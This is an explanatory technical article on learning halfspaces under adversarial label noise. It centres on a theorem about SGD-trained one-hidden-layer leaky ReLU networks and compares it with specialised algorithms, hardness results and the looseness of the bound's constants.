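# Can a neural network trained by plain SGD still classify correctly when an adversary flips some of its labels?

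## What is the puzzle, and what do its terms mean?

In binary classification, a computer learns a rule from labelled examples and uses it to sort inputs into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable posts on a website. Some of the labels are usually wrong, because people who review posts make mistakes (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) and someone with a stake in the outcome may mislabel posts on purpose. Researchers call these errors label noise, and since the 1980s they have studied how much of it a learning algorithm can tolerate.

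Wrong labels in the training set often do only mild damage to a neural network, even when nothing in the training procedure is designed to limit it. This is surprising because a network often has more adjustable numbers, called weights, than training examples. It can therefore reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, so one would expect it to learn the mistakes along with the rule. Theorists have studied this in a very simple setting, where the true rule is a straight boundary, an adversary flips some of the labels, and the network has a single hidden layer. The network is trained by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each example. Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) proved the first guarantee for that setting in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*.

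### Twenty points and a line

Suppose twenty points lie in the plane, ten on each side of the vertical axis and all at least half a unit from it. Points on the right are labelled +1 and points on the left −1. An adversary then flips two labels, one on each side, choosing points surrounded by other points.

A *halfspace*, or linear classifier, labels a point x by which side of a flat boundary through the origin it lies on. The label is sign(v·x), where v is a vector perpendicular to the boundary. Data are *linearly separable* if some halfspace classifies them without error. The twenty points are linearly separable before the flips, because v = (1, 0) classifies them all correctly. After the flips, v = (1, 0) matches eighteen of the labels, and no other halfspace matches more.

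The *margin* γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points, here at least 0.5. Many ordinary distributions have no such gap. A Gaussian, for instance, has points arbitrarily close to any line through its centre. Frei, Cao and Gu therefore also use a *soft margin*, a function φ(γ) that bounds the share of points within γ of the boundary. With a gap of 0.5, φ(γ) is zero for every γ below 0.5. For a standard Gaussian, φ(γ) = 2γ is a valid bound, so at most a fifth of the points lie within 0.1 of the boundary (the actual share is about 8%).

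The network computes

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), summed over hidden units j = 1, …, m,

and predicts the sign of f(x). Each hidden unit forms the weighted sum w_j·x and passes it through the *leaky ReLU* σ(z) = max(αz, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones by a factor α between 0 and 1. The outer weights a_j start at +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay there; training moves only the w_j. Freezing the outer weights costs little. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, show that a frozen network with twice as many hidden units can copy any network whose outer weights are free, because the size of an outer weight can move inside the unit.

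A theorem in the same paper shows that a network with m ≥ 4⌈n/(2d−2)⌉ hidden units can fit any labelling of almost any n points in d dimensions. For twenty points in the plane, forty units are enough to match every label, including the flipped ones. A network is *overparameterised* if it has enough weights to fit any labelling of its training set, and it *interpolates* the data if it matches every training label, flipped or not.

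The word "almost" in the theorem has a geometric reason. This network has no constant terms, so scaling an input by a positive number scales the output by the same number, and all points on a ray from the origin get the same predicted label. To match a flipped label, the network must therefore mislabel the whole ray through that point and, because f is continuous, a wedge around it. The wedge may be narrow or wide. Many different settings of the weights interpolate the same twenty points, and the training determines which one the network ends up with. Brutzkus and colleagues note that some of these settings do arbitrarily badly on new data.

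### How the training works

Training needs a measure of how badly the network does on an example (x, y), usually the *logistic loss*, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). The product y f(x) is positive when the prediction matches the label, and its absolute value grows with the network's confidence. The loss is about 0.05 when the product is 3, 0.69 when it is 0, and 3.05 when it is −3.

SGD takes one example at a time and moves each w_j a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that example:

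w_j ← w_j + η · g · y · a_j · σ′(w_j·x) · x, with g = 1/(1 + e^(y f(x))).

Here η is the learning rate and σ′ is the slope of the leaky ReLU, either 1 or α. The factor g scales the update from each example. It is about 0.05 for an example classified correctly with y f(x) = 3, and about 0.95 for one misclassified with y f(x) = −3. So as the network learns the true rule better, each example with a flipped label produces a larger update against that rule.

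*Online* SGD uses each example once, so T steps use T examples and each wrong label contributes to only one update. *Multi-pass* SGD reuses examples, so a flipped label can contribute to many updates, until the network fits it. Full-batch gradient descent also reuses its data, since every step averages the gradients of all n examples. The theorem of Frei, Cao and Gu concerns online SGD. A separate body of results, on *benign overfitting*, concerns training that continues to interpolation and still ends with test error close to the best possible.

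### Who chooses the flips

Let ν(x) denote the probability that the label of input x is flipped, and ν the average of ν(x) over the data. Theorists distinguish three kinds of label noise by which values of ν(x) each kind allows.

Under *random classification noise*, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988, ν(x) is the same for every x. At a rate of 10%, about a hundred labels in a thousand are flipped at random, regardless of x.

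*Massart noise* lets the noise rate vary with x but caps it at a fixed level below one half. With a cap of 40%, the noise could flip 40% of the labels in the fifth of the data nearest the boundary and 2.5% of the rest, which again makes about a hundred wrong labels in a thousand. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent description, in which a fraction of the examples is selected at random and an adversary controls the labels of only those examples. Under either description, the correct label is more likely than the wrong one at every point, so repeated draws from the same point would eventually reveal it.

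Under *adversarial label noise*, the adversary may look at x and flip its label with any probability ν(x) from 0 to 1, subject only to a limit on the average. With a budget of 10%, the adversary can flip every label in a region that holds a tenth of the data. The correct label then never appears in that region, so more data will not help. Frei, Cao and Gu identify this setting with *agnostic learning*, which assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs. From the examples alone, nobody could tell whether the labels came from a halfspace and were then corrupted, or came from a different rule.

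This adversary differs from the attackers in poisoning attacks and adversarial examples. In the setting of Frei, Cao and Gu, the adversary fixes the flip probabilities first, and training and test examples then come from the same corrupted source. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, separates such noise processes from poisoning attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a training set. With adversarial examples, the attacker changes the input, such as a few pixels of an image, and leaves the label alone.

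The natural benchmark is OPT, the error rate of the best halfspace on the corrupted distribution. If the clean data are linearly separable, the true halfspace errs only on flipped labels, so OPT is at most the average flip rate ν. Under random or Massart noise, OPT equals ν because the true label is the better guess at every point. An adversary can make OPT lower than ν. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, and the adversary flips exactly those labels on which the true line and a line tilted by 18 degrees disagree. This flips 10% of the labels, but the tilted line fits the corrupted data perfectly, so OPT is zero. Frei, Cao and Gu write OPT as equal to the average flip rate, which is correct for most kinds of noise one would think of but not for cases like this.

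### Two ways to keep score

Which line scores better depends on whether the test labels are corrupted. The tilted line has zero error on corrupted test labels and 10% error on clean ones, and the reverse holds for the true line.

A classifier's error rates on the clean and corrupted labels can differ by at most ν, the share of examples whose labels were flipped. On every other example the two labels agree, so a prediction is either right on both or wrong on both. The proof in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) uses one direction of this bound, that error on corrupted labels is at most ν plus error on clean labels.

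Under random classification noise with flip rate ν, a classifier with clean error e has a corrupted error of exactly ν + (1 − 2ν)e, so at a 10% flip rate a clean error of 5% becomes 14%. Frei, Cao and Gu bound the corrupted error, while Wei Hu and colleagues, in an earlier analysis of very wide networks under random classification noise, bounded the clean error. Comparing theorems requires checking which error each one bounds, because a corrupted error of 10% at a flip rate of 10% may correspond to a clean error of zero.

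### Where the puzzle came from

The standard way to keep a network from learning mistakes is *explicit regularisation*, a penalty or technique added to training to discourage overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, such as cropped images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much these techniques contribute to a network's success, and what happens when the labels contain no pattern to learn.

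They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained several standard networks by SGD, with the same settings as for the true labels. The results without weight decay or data augmentation were:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
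|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels memorised nearly all of them but learned nothing that helped them classify new images. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels.

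Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. The network fitted every training label at every p they tried, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as p approached 1. So it learned from the signal that remained while memorising the noise. Because the noise was random, the experiment gives no direct evidence about an adversary who chooses which labels to flip.

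These results show that capacity, meaning how flexibly a class of models can fit data, is not enough to explain generalisation. The same network, trained with the same procedure, did well on new data when its training labels were true and no better than chance when they were random. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the experiment also rules out the explanation that SGD reaches only a small and simple part of what the network could express. If that part were simple, SGD should have failed to fit the random labels, but it fitted them.

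Explicit regularisation was not a much better explanation. With cropping and weight decay, the small Inception network reached 89.05% on true labels, only about three points more than without them. On ImageNet, regularisation raised accuracy much more, from 59.80% to 77.84%. But even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, and with dropout and weight decay, the network still matched 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels.

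That leaves *implicit regularisation*, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues worked out the clearest case, a linear model with at least as many weights as examples. If the weights start at zero, the weight vector is always a combination of the training inputs, because each SGD step adds a multiple of one of them. If the inputs are also linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the shortest weight vector that does, even though nothing in the loss favours short vectors.

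It is less clear whether shortness explains good predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, raised the length of this solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that calling such a property "simplicity" does not connect it to generalisation, and they know of no theorem that does. Researchers can avoid the issue by analysing the training run directly, on data simple enough to allow it. Brutzkus and colleagues did this in 2017 for leaky ReLU networks on linearly separable data with correct labels, and Frei, Cao and Gu adapted the argument to data where an adversary has flipped some of the labels.

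## How much harder is learning when an adversary chooses which labels to flip?

A guarantee for a neural network is hard to judge without knowing what other methods achieve on the same data. Halfspaces are easy to learn from clean labels, because linear programming finds a separating boundary in time polynomial in the dimension d. When some labels are wrong, the usual goal is to reach an error of OPT + ε, for any ε > 0, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

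The difficulty is computational. On the order of d/ε² examples are enough to estimate the error of every halfspace to within ε, whatever the noise, so a learner with unlimited time could simply pick the best one. But finding the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes on a noisy training set is NP-hard, as Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) point out in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*. How far efficient algorithms get depends on the noise:

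| Noise | Best known error in polynomial time, any inputs | Best known time to reach OPT + ε, Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | OPT + ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Massart, with cap ν_max below 1/2 | ν_max + ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Adversarial | about d · OPT | d^Õ(1/ε²) |

The tilde in Õ hides logarithmic factors.

### Random and Massart noise

Random label noise makes learning only a little harder. If each label flips with probability ν, any average of the label times a function of the input shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ν, so an algorithm that works from such averages can correct for the shrinkage. In the 1990s, Avrim Blum and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches OPT + ε on any inputs.

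Under Massart noise the shrinkage varies from point to point in an unknown way, and for decades nobody had an efficient algorithm with any useful guarantee for arbitrary inputs. In 2019 Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found one with error ν_max + ε, where ν_max is the cap on the flip probability. This can be far above OPT, as in the earlier example with a 40% cap, where OPT is 10% but the guarantee is 40%. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) cites strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better on arbitrary inputs. On Gaussian inputs the gap between the guarantee and OPT disappears, provided the cap stays a fixed distance below one half.

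The 2025 progress on Massart noise concerns the number of examples needed when the data have a margin γ. Diakonikolas and Zarifis, and independently Chandrasekaran and colleagues, reduced it from about 1/(γ⁴ε³) to about 1/(γ²ε²), which for γ = ε = 0.1 means from ten million to ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best known algorithms for random noise need just as many. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their method the Perspectron, and its update takes one line:

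w ← w + η · (y − β · sign(w·x)) · x / (|w·x| + γ), with β = 1 − 2ν_max.

With a cap of 10%, β is 0.8. The bracket then has magnitude 1.8 for a misclassified example and 0.2 for a correctly classified one, so mistakes count nine times as much. The division evens out the influence of points at different distances from the current boundary, and the added γ keeps the step bounded when a point lies almost on that boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the average step moves w towards the true boundary whenever the current error is above ν_max + ε.

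### Adversarial noise on arbitrary inputs

That argument assumes that the correct label is the more likely one at every point. Adversarial noise removes this assumption, and with it most of the guarantees that efficient algorithms have on arbitrary inputs. Even *weak learning*, which requires only an error slightly below one half, becomes NP-hard for algorithms that must output a halfspace. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proved this in 2006 for real-valued inputs, and Guruswami and Raghavendra proved it for inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a halfspace that fits 51% of the labels, even when some halfspace fits 99%.

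A neural network does not have to output a halfspace, so these proofs do not apply to it. Amit Daniely's *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) does apply, because it rules out weak learning by any efficient algorithm, whatever kind of classifier the algorithm outputs. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell random systems of parity equations from nearly solvable ones, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If it holds, no network that trains in polynomial time can tolerate adversarial noise on all inputs.

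Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that even with a margin γ, the best known algorithms for adversarial noise take time exponential in 1/γ, 1/ε or both. But the hard cases rely on contrived inputs as well as contrived labels, and most positive results assume that the inputs follow some reasonable distribution but let the labels be arbitrary.

### What OPT + ε costs on Gaussian inputs

Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian. In 2008 Adam Kalai and colleagues reached OPT + ε with *polynomial regression*, which Kou and Meka (2025) restate in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*:

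1. Expand each input into all products of at most k of its coordinates.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree k that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the examples.
3. Predict sign(p(x) − t), choosing the threshold t that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

A halfspace is a step function along one direction, and a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate it. If some polynomial of degree k is within ε of the best halfspace on average, the output has error at most OPT + ε. Daniely (2014) explains in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* that without the third step, the argument would give only the weaker bound 2 · OPT + ε.

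The computation grows quickly with the degree k, because the number of products grows like d^k. For Gaussian inputs k has to be about 1/ε², so with d = 100 and ε = 0.1 there are roughly 100^100 products. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) showed that a degree of about 1/ε² also suffices for many sets with more complicated boundaries, where the earlier general analysis needed 1/ε⁴. This result does not make learning halfspaces any faster.

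A much faster algorithm is unlikely to exist. *Statistical query* algorithms use the data only through estimated averages, as most known learning methods do. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) lists a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²) for these algorithms, which matches polynomial regression up to logarithms in the exponent. The bound requires no unproved assumption, but it does not rule out a faster algorithm that uses individual examples rather than only averages.

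Cryptographic lower bounds apply to every algorithm but rest on an assumption. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) assume that no subexponential-time algorithm solves *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering a secret vector from noisy linear equations in modular arithmetic. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner reaches error OPT + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), for any c > 0. Polynomial regression runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, so the problem becomes hard when ε has to shrink as the dimension grows, even at this very slow rate.

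Both kinds of proof use data on which even the best halfspace does only slightly better than a coin flip. In Huang and Juba's proof, the labels alternate in stripes along a hidden direction, so OPT is close to one half. Goel and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such data from data with completely random labels. The lower bounds therefore leave open whether learning is easier when only a few labels are wrong.

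### Settling for a multiple of OPT

Learning despite adversarial label flips is easier when the inputs follow certain distributions, at least if an error somewhat above OPT is acceptable. In 2009 Klivans, Long and Servedio gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error about OPT^(1/3) for *isotropic log-concave* inputs. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Examples are the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex body. It is isotropic if its mean is zero and its variance is the same in every direction. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Kalai and colleagues had earlier proved a better bound, OPT · √log(1/OPT).

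Awasthi and colleagues brought the error down to a constant multiple of OPT for all isotropic log-concave inputs. They used *localisation*, which repeatedly narrows attention to the examples near the current boundary:

1. Start from a rough guess w.
2. Keep only the examples in a band |w·x| < b around the current boundary.
3. Among the vectors close to w, find the one with the lowest hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ), on those examples, with τ scaled to the width of the band.
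4. Replace w by that vector, shrink b by a constant factor and go back to step 2.

Narrowing helps because the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere outside the band. If the band holds 20% of the data, a 5% error rate inside it adds only one percentage point to the overall error, so each round can make progress without being very accurate. Narrowing also limits the damage from flipped labels, because the band excludes points far from the boundary. The hinge loss of a misclassified point grows with its distance from the boundary, so on the full data a few distant flips could outweigh many correct labels.

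The band cannot shrink forever. An adversary who flips 1% of all labels can flip up to 5% of the labels in a band that holds 20% of the data, and up to half of them in a band that holds 2%. With half flipped, the labels in the band may carry no information. The procedure therefore has to stop while the band's share of the data is still several times the share of flipped labels, which is why the final error is a multiple of OPT.

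For uniform inputs on a sphere, Daniely's 2014 algorithm achieves error (1 + δ)OPT + ε for any δ > 0, so the multiple of OPT can be as close to one as the user likes. It uses localisation to find a good w, then keeps w's predictions except in a narrow strip around the boundary, where it uses a polynomial fitted by regression. The running time is polynomial for fixed δ, but the exponent of d grows like log³(1/δ)/δ², which is above a thousand at δ = 0.1, ignoring constants. The output is not a halfspace, but *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) gives a version that returns one.

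This partly answers the question that the lower bounds left open, because it shows that the problem gets easier when fewer labels are wrong. To get within 0.001 of OPT when OPT is 0.01, Daniely's method needs δ = 0.1 and an exponent of order 1,000, whereas polynomial regression on all the data needs ε = 0.001 and an exponent of order 1,000,000. Both exponents are too large for practical use.

### Ordinary SGD on an unusual loss

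These algorithms look nothing like the training of a neural network. The method in Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, comes much closer. It trains a single weight vector by SGD, and the only unusual ingredient is the loss:

L(w) = average of 1/(1 + e^(y(w·x)/s)), with w kept at length one.

This loss is a smoothed count of mistakes. With s = 0.1, a correctly classified point at distance 0.5 from the boundary has a loss of 0.007, and a misclassified one has a loss of 0.993. For a misclassified point at distance 5, the loss is still only about 1. The size of the update to w depends on the slope of this curve, which is 2.5 at the boundary and only 0.07 at distance 0.5. Examples near the boundary therefore dominate the updates, much as they do in localisation, and a flipped label far from the boundary has almost no influence.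 With the logistic loss, by contrast, the update from a confidently misclassified example approaches full strength.

s must not be too small, for the same reason that the band must not shrink too far. If it is, nearly all the weight falls on points close to the boundary, and the adversary may have flipped every one of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when s is a sufficiently large multiple of OPT, the gradient stays bounded away from zero unless w or −w lies within an angle of order s of the best halfspace. SGD on this loss finds a w with a small gradient, so it reaches error O(OPT) + ε after about d/ε⁴ examples. OPT is unknown in practice, so the user has to try a range of values for s and test the results.

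The theorem covers log-concave input distributions and many with heavier tails. It depends on the loss being non-convex, because Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that no convex loss achieves O(OPT), even on Gaussian inputs. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) come within a logarithmic factor of O(OPT) in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* by running two convex methods in sequence.

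For OPT = 0.01, with constants ignored and ε negligible, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | Inputs | Error | At OPT = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, high degree | Gaussian | OPT | 0.010, but not in polynomial time |
| Kalai and colleagues, polynomial time | uniform on a sphere | OPT · √log(1/OPT) | 0.021 |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | log-concave | OPT^(1/3) | 0.215 |
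| Awasthi and colleagues | log-concave | OPT | 0.010 |
| Daniely, δ = 0.1 | uniform on a sphere | 1.1 · OPT | 0.011 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | log-concave and some heavier-tailed | OPT | 0.010 |

The table compares how the errors shrink as OPT goes to zero and ignores constants, which makes some of the guarantees look stronger than they are. For Gaussian inputs, the explicit constants in the main lemma of Diakonikolas and colleagues work out to a factor of about two billion in front of OPT. The true behaviour is probably far better, but at OPT = 0.01 the theorem as proved guarantees nothing.

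### Off-centre boundaries and discrete inputs

Most of these results assume that the boundary passes through the centre of the data. If it doesn't, one side may hold only a small share p of the inputs, and noise affecting a fraction OPT of all labels can affect a fraction OPT/p of the labels on that side. For general log-concave inputs, the known polynomial-time bounds were of square-root type until November 2026, when *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) proved an error bound of C · OPT + ε for a fixed constant C and any offset. The algorithm restricts the data to a region where the two sides are roughly balanced and learns a boundary there using a sigmoid loss like the one above. Zheng shows that the overall error is at most about p times the error inside the region, which cancels the factor 1/p.

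Discrete inputs cause a different problem because many of them can lie exactly on the boundary. Suppose every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 0. Half of all inputs lie on this boundary, so a band around it contains at least half the data however narrow it is, and localisation makes no progress.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for this case that is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. It first identifies the few coordinates with the most influence on the label. The combined effect of the many small weights that remain is close to Gaussian noise, so the algorithm can learn the large weights first and the small ones afterwards. The error is of order OPT^(1/25) + ε, which is a very weak bound. At OPT = 0.01 the first term is 0.83,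 worse than guessing, and it falls below one half only when OPT is under about 3 in 100 million. The researchers think the exponent can be improved.

Kou and Meka set an easier target instead. Their learner has to do about as well as the best halfspace does on inputs with a few coordinates flipped at random, so it doesn't have to match a halfspace that works only on the exact inputs. It runs in polynomial time for each fixed accuracy and rate of coordinate flips, and it works for a much wider range of distributions on the hypercube.

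### Adversaries who also change the inputs

Under *malicious noise*, each example is clean with probability 1 − ν, and otherwise the adversary chooses both the input and the label. Kearns and Li showed in 1988 that if the data may follow any distribution, no algorithm can guarantee an error on clean data below ν/(1 − ν), which is about 11% at a noise rate of 10%. Awasthi and colleagues come within a constant factor of this limit when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution. They add a step to localisation that gives less weight to examples in the band that make the spread in some direction suspiciously large.

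Stronger assumptions on the data avoid the limit. Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, assumes both a margin and inputs drawn from a mixture of a few concentrated log-concave clusters. For any candidate boundary, nearly every clean point then has many other clean points at almost the same signed distance from the boundary. If the boundary misclassifies one such point, the others are also misclassified or barely correct, and together they affect a suitably weighted hinge loss more than the invented examples do. The clean error can then be as small as desired while the noise rate stays fixed. Shen proves this for a noise rate of only 2^(−32), or about one example in four billion. Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, raise the rate to 2^(−28) for halfspaces that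 depend on few coordinates, and say that more careful constants would allow a much higher rate.

Kunal Talwar showed in 2020 that plain hinge-loss minimisation withstands a constant rate of adversarial label flips under the same two conditions. This is directly relevant to neural networks because it means a simple training method can recover almost all of the true rule from adversarially flipped labels, if the data are separated and clustered enough.

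A still stronger adversary sees the whole clean sample and replaces a share ν of it, so it can also delete informative examples. A halfspace that fits the corrupted sample as well as possible may have a clean error of 2ν, with up to ν from surviving clean examples that it gets wrong and up to ν from the deleted ones. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, reach ν + ε, the best possible, with a classifier that makes some of its predictions at random. To see why randomness helps, suppose two candidate rules disagree on a single input that makes up 2ν of the data. If the adversary changes half of that input's labels, the sample looks the same whichever rule is correct. Any fixed prediction for that input has an error of 2ν under one of the rules, while a coin flip has an error of ν on average under either. For a halfspace on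 Gaussian inputs, the algorithm takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), as polynomial regression does when the adversary only flips labels.

### Checking which noise is present

The fast algorithms for Massart noise lose their guarantee if the noise is adversarial, and a user usually cannot tell which kind of noise is present. Goel and colleagues built the first efficient test for this problem. Their procedure either rejects the training set or outputs a halfspace with a certificate that its error is at most OPT + ε. The certificate is valid however the data were generated. If the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart with a cap below one half, the procedure accepts with high probability. It runs in polynomial time, so a user can try it first and use polynomial regression only if it rejects.

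For adversarial noise, the corresponding tests check only the inputs. *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that accepts Gaussian inputs with high probability. Whenever the test accepts, the learned classifier is guaranteed an error of about √OPT, for boundaries with any offset.

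## What has been proved about networks trained by plain SGD?

One theorem covers adversarial label noise for the leaky ReLU network described at the start, at every width. Frei, Cao and Gu presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2021. In *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020), they had proved bounds with the same rates for a single linear classifier trained by gradient descent. The 2021 theorem extends those bounds to a network that may have enough capacity to fit the flipped labels.

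### The theorem

Let v* be the halfspace with the lowest error on the corrupted distribution, so that its error is OPT. The theorem assumes the following:

1. The inputs are *sub-exponential* with constant C. For every vector v of length one, |v·x| exceeds t with probability at most e^(−t/C).
2. The mean squared length of the inputs is at most B², and the learning rate η is at most 1/B².
3. φ is a valid soft-margin function for v*.
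4. The outer weights stay fixed at ±1/√m, and the loss is the logistic loss.

The number of hidden units m and the starting values of the inner weights are arbitrary. Let G be the length of all the starting weights taken as one long vector, or 1 if that is larger. Then for any γ between 0 and 1, online SGD run for about

T = G / (η γ² (φ(γ) + OPT)²)

steps, ignoring a constant that depends on α, passes through a network whose expected error is at most

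(4/α) · [ φ(γ) + OPT + (C/γ) · (1 + log(1/OPT)) · OPT ].

The expectation is over the random draw of the training examples, and the error counts mistakes on corrupted test labels.

The first term in the bracket counts every point within γ of the boundary as a potential loss, and the second is the share of labels that v* gets wrong. The third weights those labels by their distance from the boundary, in units of γ. SGD moves the weights by a multiple of x, and under the logistic loss that multiple is close to its maximum when an example is confidently misclassified, so flips far from the boundary do the most damage. An adversary who can flip a fraction OPT of the labels would therefore choose the most distant points. If the tails shrink like e^(−t/C), those points lie on average C(1 + log(1/OPT)) from the boundary, or 5.6 · C at OPT = 0.01.

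### What the assumptions are for

The sub-exponential condition limits how far away those flips can be. Gaussians and all isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy it, but heavy-tailed distributions do not. If every input has norm at most 1, the logarithm disappears and the bracket becomes φ(γ) + (1 + 1/γ) · OPT.

The limit on the learning rate η keeps single updates from being too large. One update changes the network's output on the example just used by at most η times the squared length of x, so with η ≤ 1/B² the average change is at most 1. For isotropic inputs, the mean squared length equals the dimension d, so the learning rate must be at most 1/d and the number of steps grows in proportion to d. For inputs of bounded length, the number of steps does not depend on the dimension.

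The leaky ReLU has a slope of at least α everywhere, so every hidden unit responds to every example. The proof also uses the identity z · σ′(z) = σ(z), which fails for smooth activation functions. Frei, Cao and Gu note that other fixed outer weights work too, though the number of steps may grow with the width if the length of the outer weight vector is far from 1. The logistic loss can also be replaced by any convex, decreasing, twice differentiable loss whose slope is nonzero at zero, at most 1 in magnitude everywhere, and at most 1/z in magnitude for z ≥ 1.

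The error bound does not depend on the width m or the starting weights, but the starting weights affect the number of steps. If each starting weight is random with variance 1/m, G is about √d regardless of width. With variance 1, G is about √(md), which is about 316 for 1,000 hidden units and 100 input dimensions. So the training time is independent of width only if the starting weights shrink as the network gets wider, as they do in common initialisation schemes.

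### Data with a gap and data without one

The choice of γ is free. A larger γ makes distant flips count for less but puts more points inside the margin. Frei, Cao and Gu work out two cases.

If every input lies at least γ from the best boundary, then φ contributes nothing, and the error is

Õ(OPT/γ) after about G/(η γ² OPT²) steps.

The second case covers *anti-concentrated* inputs. This means that the density of the data along any single direction never exceeds some constant U, so at most a share 2Uγ of the points lies within γ of any boundary through the origin. Isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy this with U = 1. The best γ is then roughly √OPT, and the error is

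Õ(√OPT) after about G/(η OPT³) steps.

This step count is larger than necessary, since putting γ = √OPT into the theorem itself gives G/(η OPT²).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, an OPT of 1% gives an error bound of 2% for data with a margin of 0.5, and 10%, the square root of OPT, for Gaussian data. The localisation method of Awasthi and colleagues and the non-convex SGD of Diakonikolas and colleagues reach a constant multiple of OPT on Gaussian data. Plain network training therefore has a weaker guarantee than the best specialised algorithms, though this doesn't settle whether the square root is unavoidable.

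### What the constants do to the bound

The constants change this picture considerably. Take a margin of γ = 0.5, a leak of α = 0.1, C = 1 and OPT = 0.01. The bound is then

(4/0.1) · [1 + 2 · (1 + 4.6)] · 0.01 ≈ 4.9.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not limit the error in this case. The bound falls below one half, the error rate of a coin flip, only when OPT drops to about 0.0007, or seven wrong labels in ten thousand.

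Strictly, the figure of 4.9 should be about 5.4, because the theorem's definition of sub-exponential tails omits a factor of 2. The usual definition bounds the tail by 2e^(−t/C). Without the 2, no distribution with a hard margin qualifies, because all of its points lie at least γ from the boundary and the definition allows only a share e^(−γ/C) to lie that far away. Restoring the 2 barely changes the threshold of 0.0007.

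Other choices give the following, with the best γ in the Gaussian case:

| Data | Leak α | Bound at OPT = 0.01 | OPT at which the bound reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.5, C = 1 | 1 (a linear network) | 0.49 | about 0.01 |
| Margin 0.5, C = 1 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.0007 |
| Margin 0.5, C = 1 | 0.01 | 49 | 0.00006 |
| Margin 0.5, inputs no longer than 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.004 |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.1 | 19 | 0.000003 |

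At α = 1 the leaky ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the network is a linear classifier. Even then, when OPT = 0.01, the bound is barely better than guessing. Much of the bound's looseness therefore doesn't come from using a neural network.

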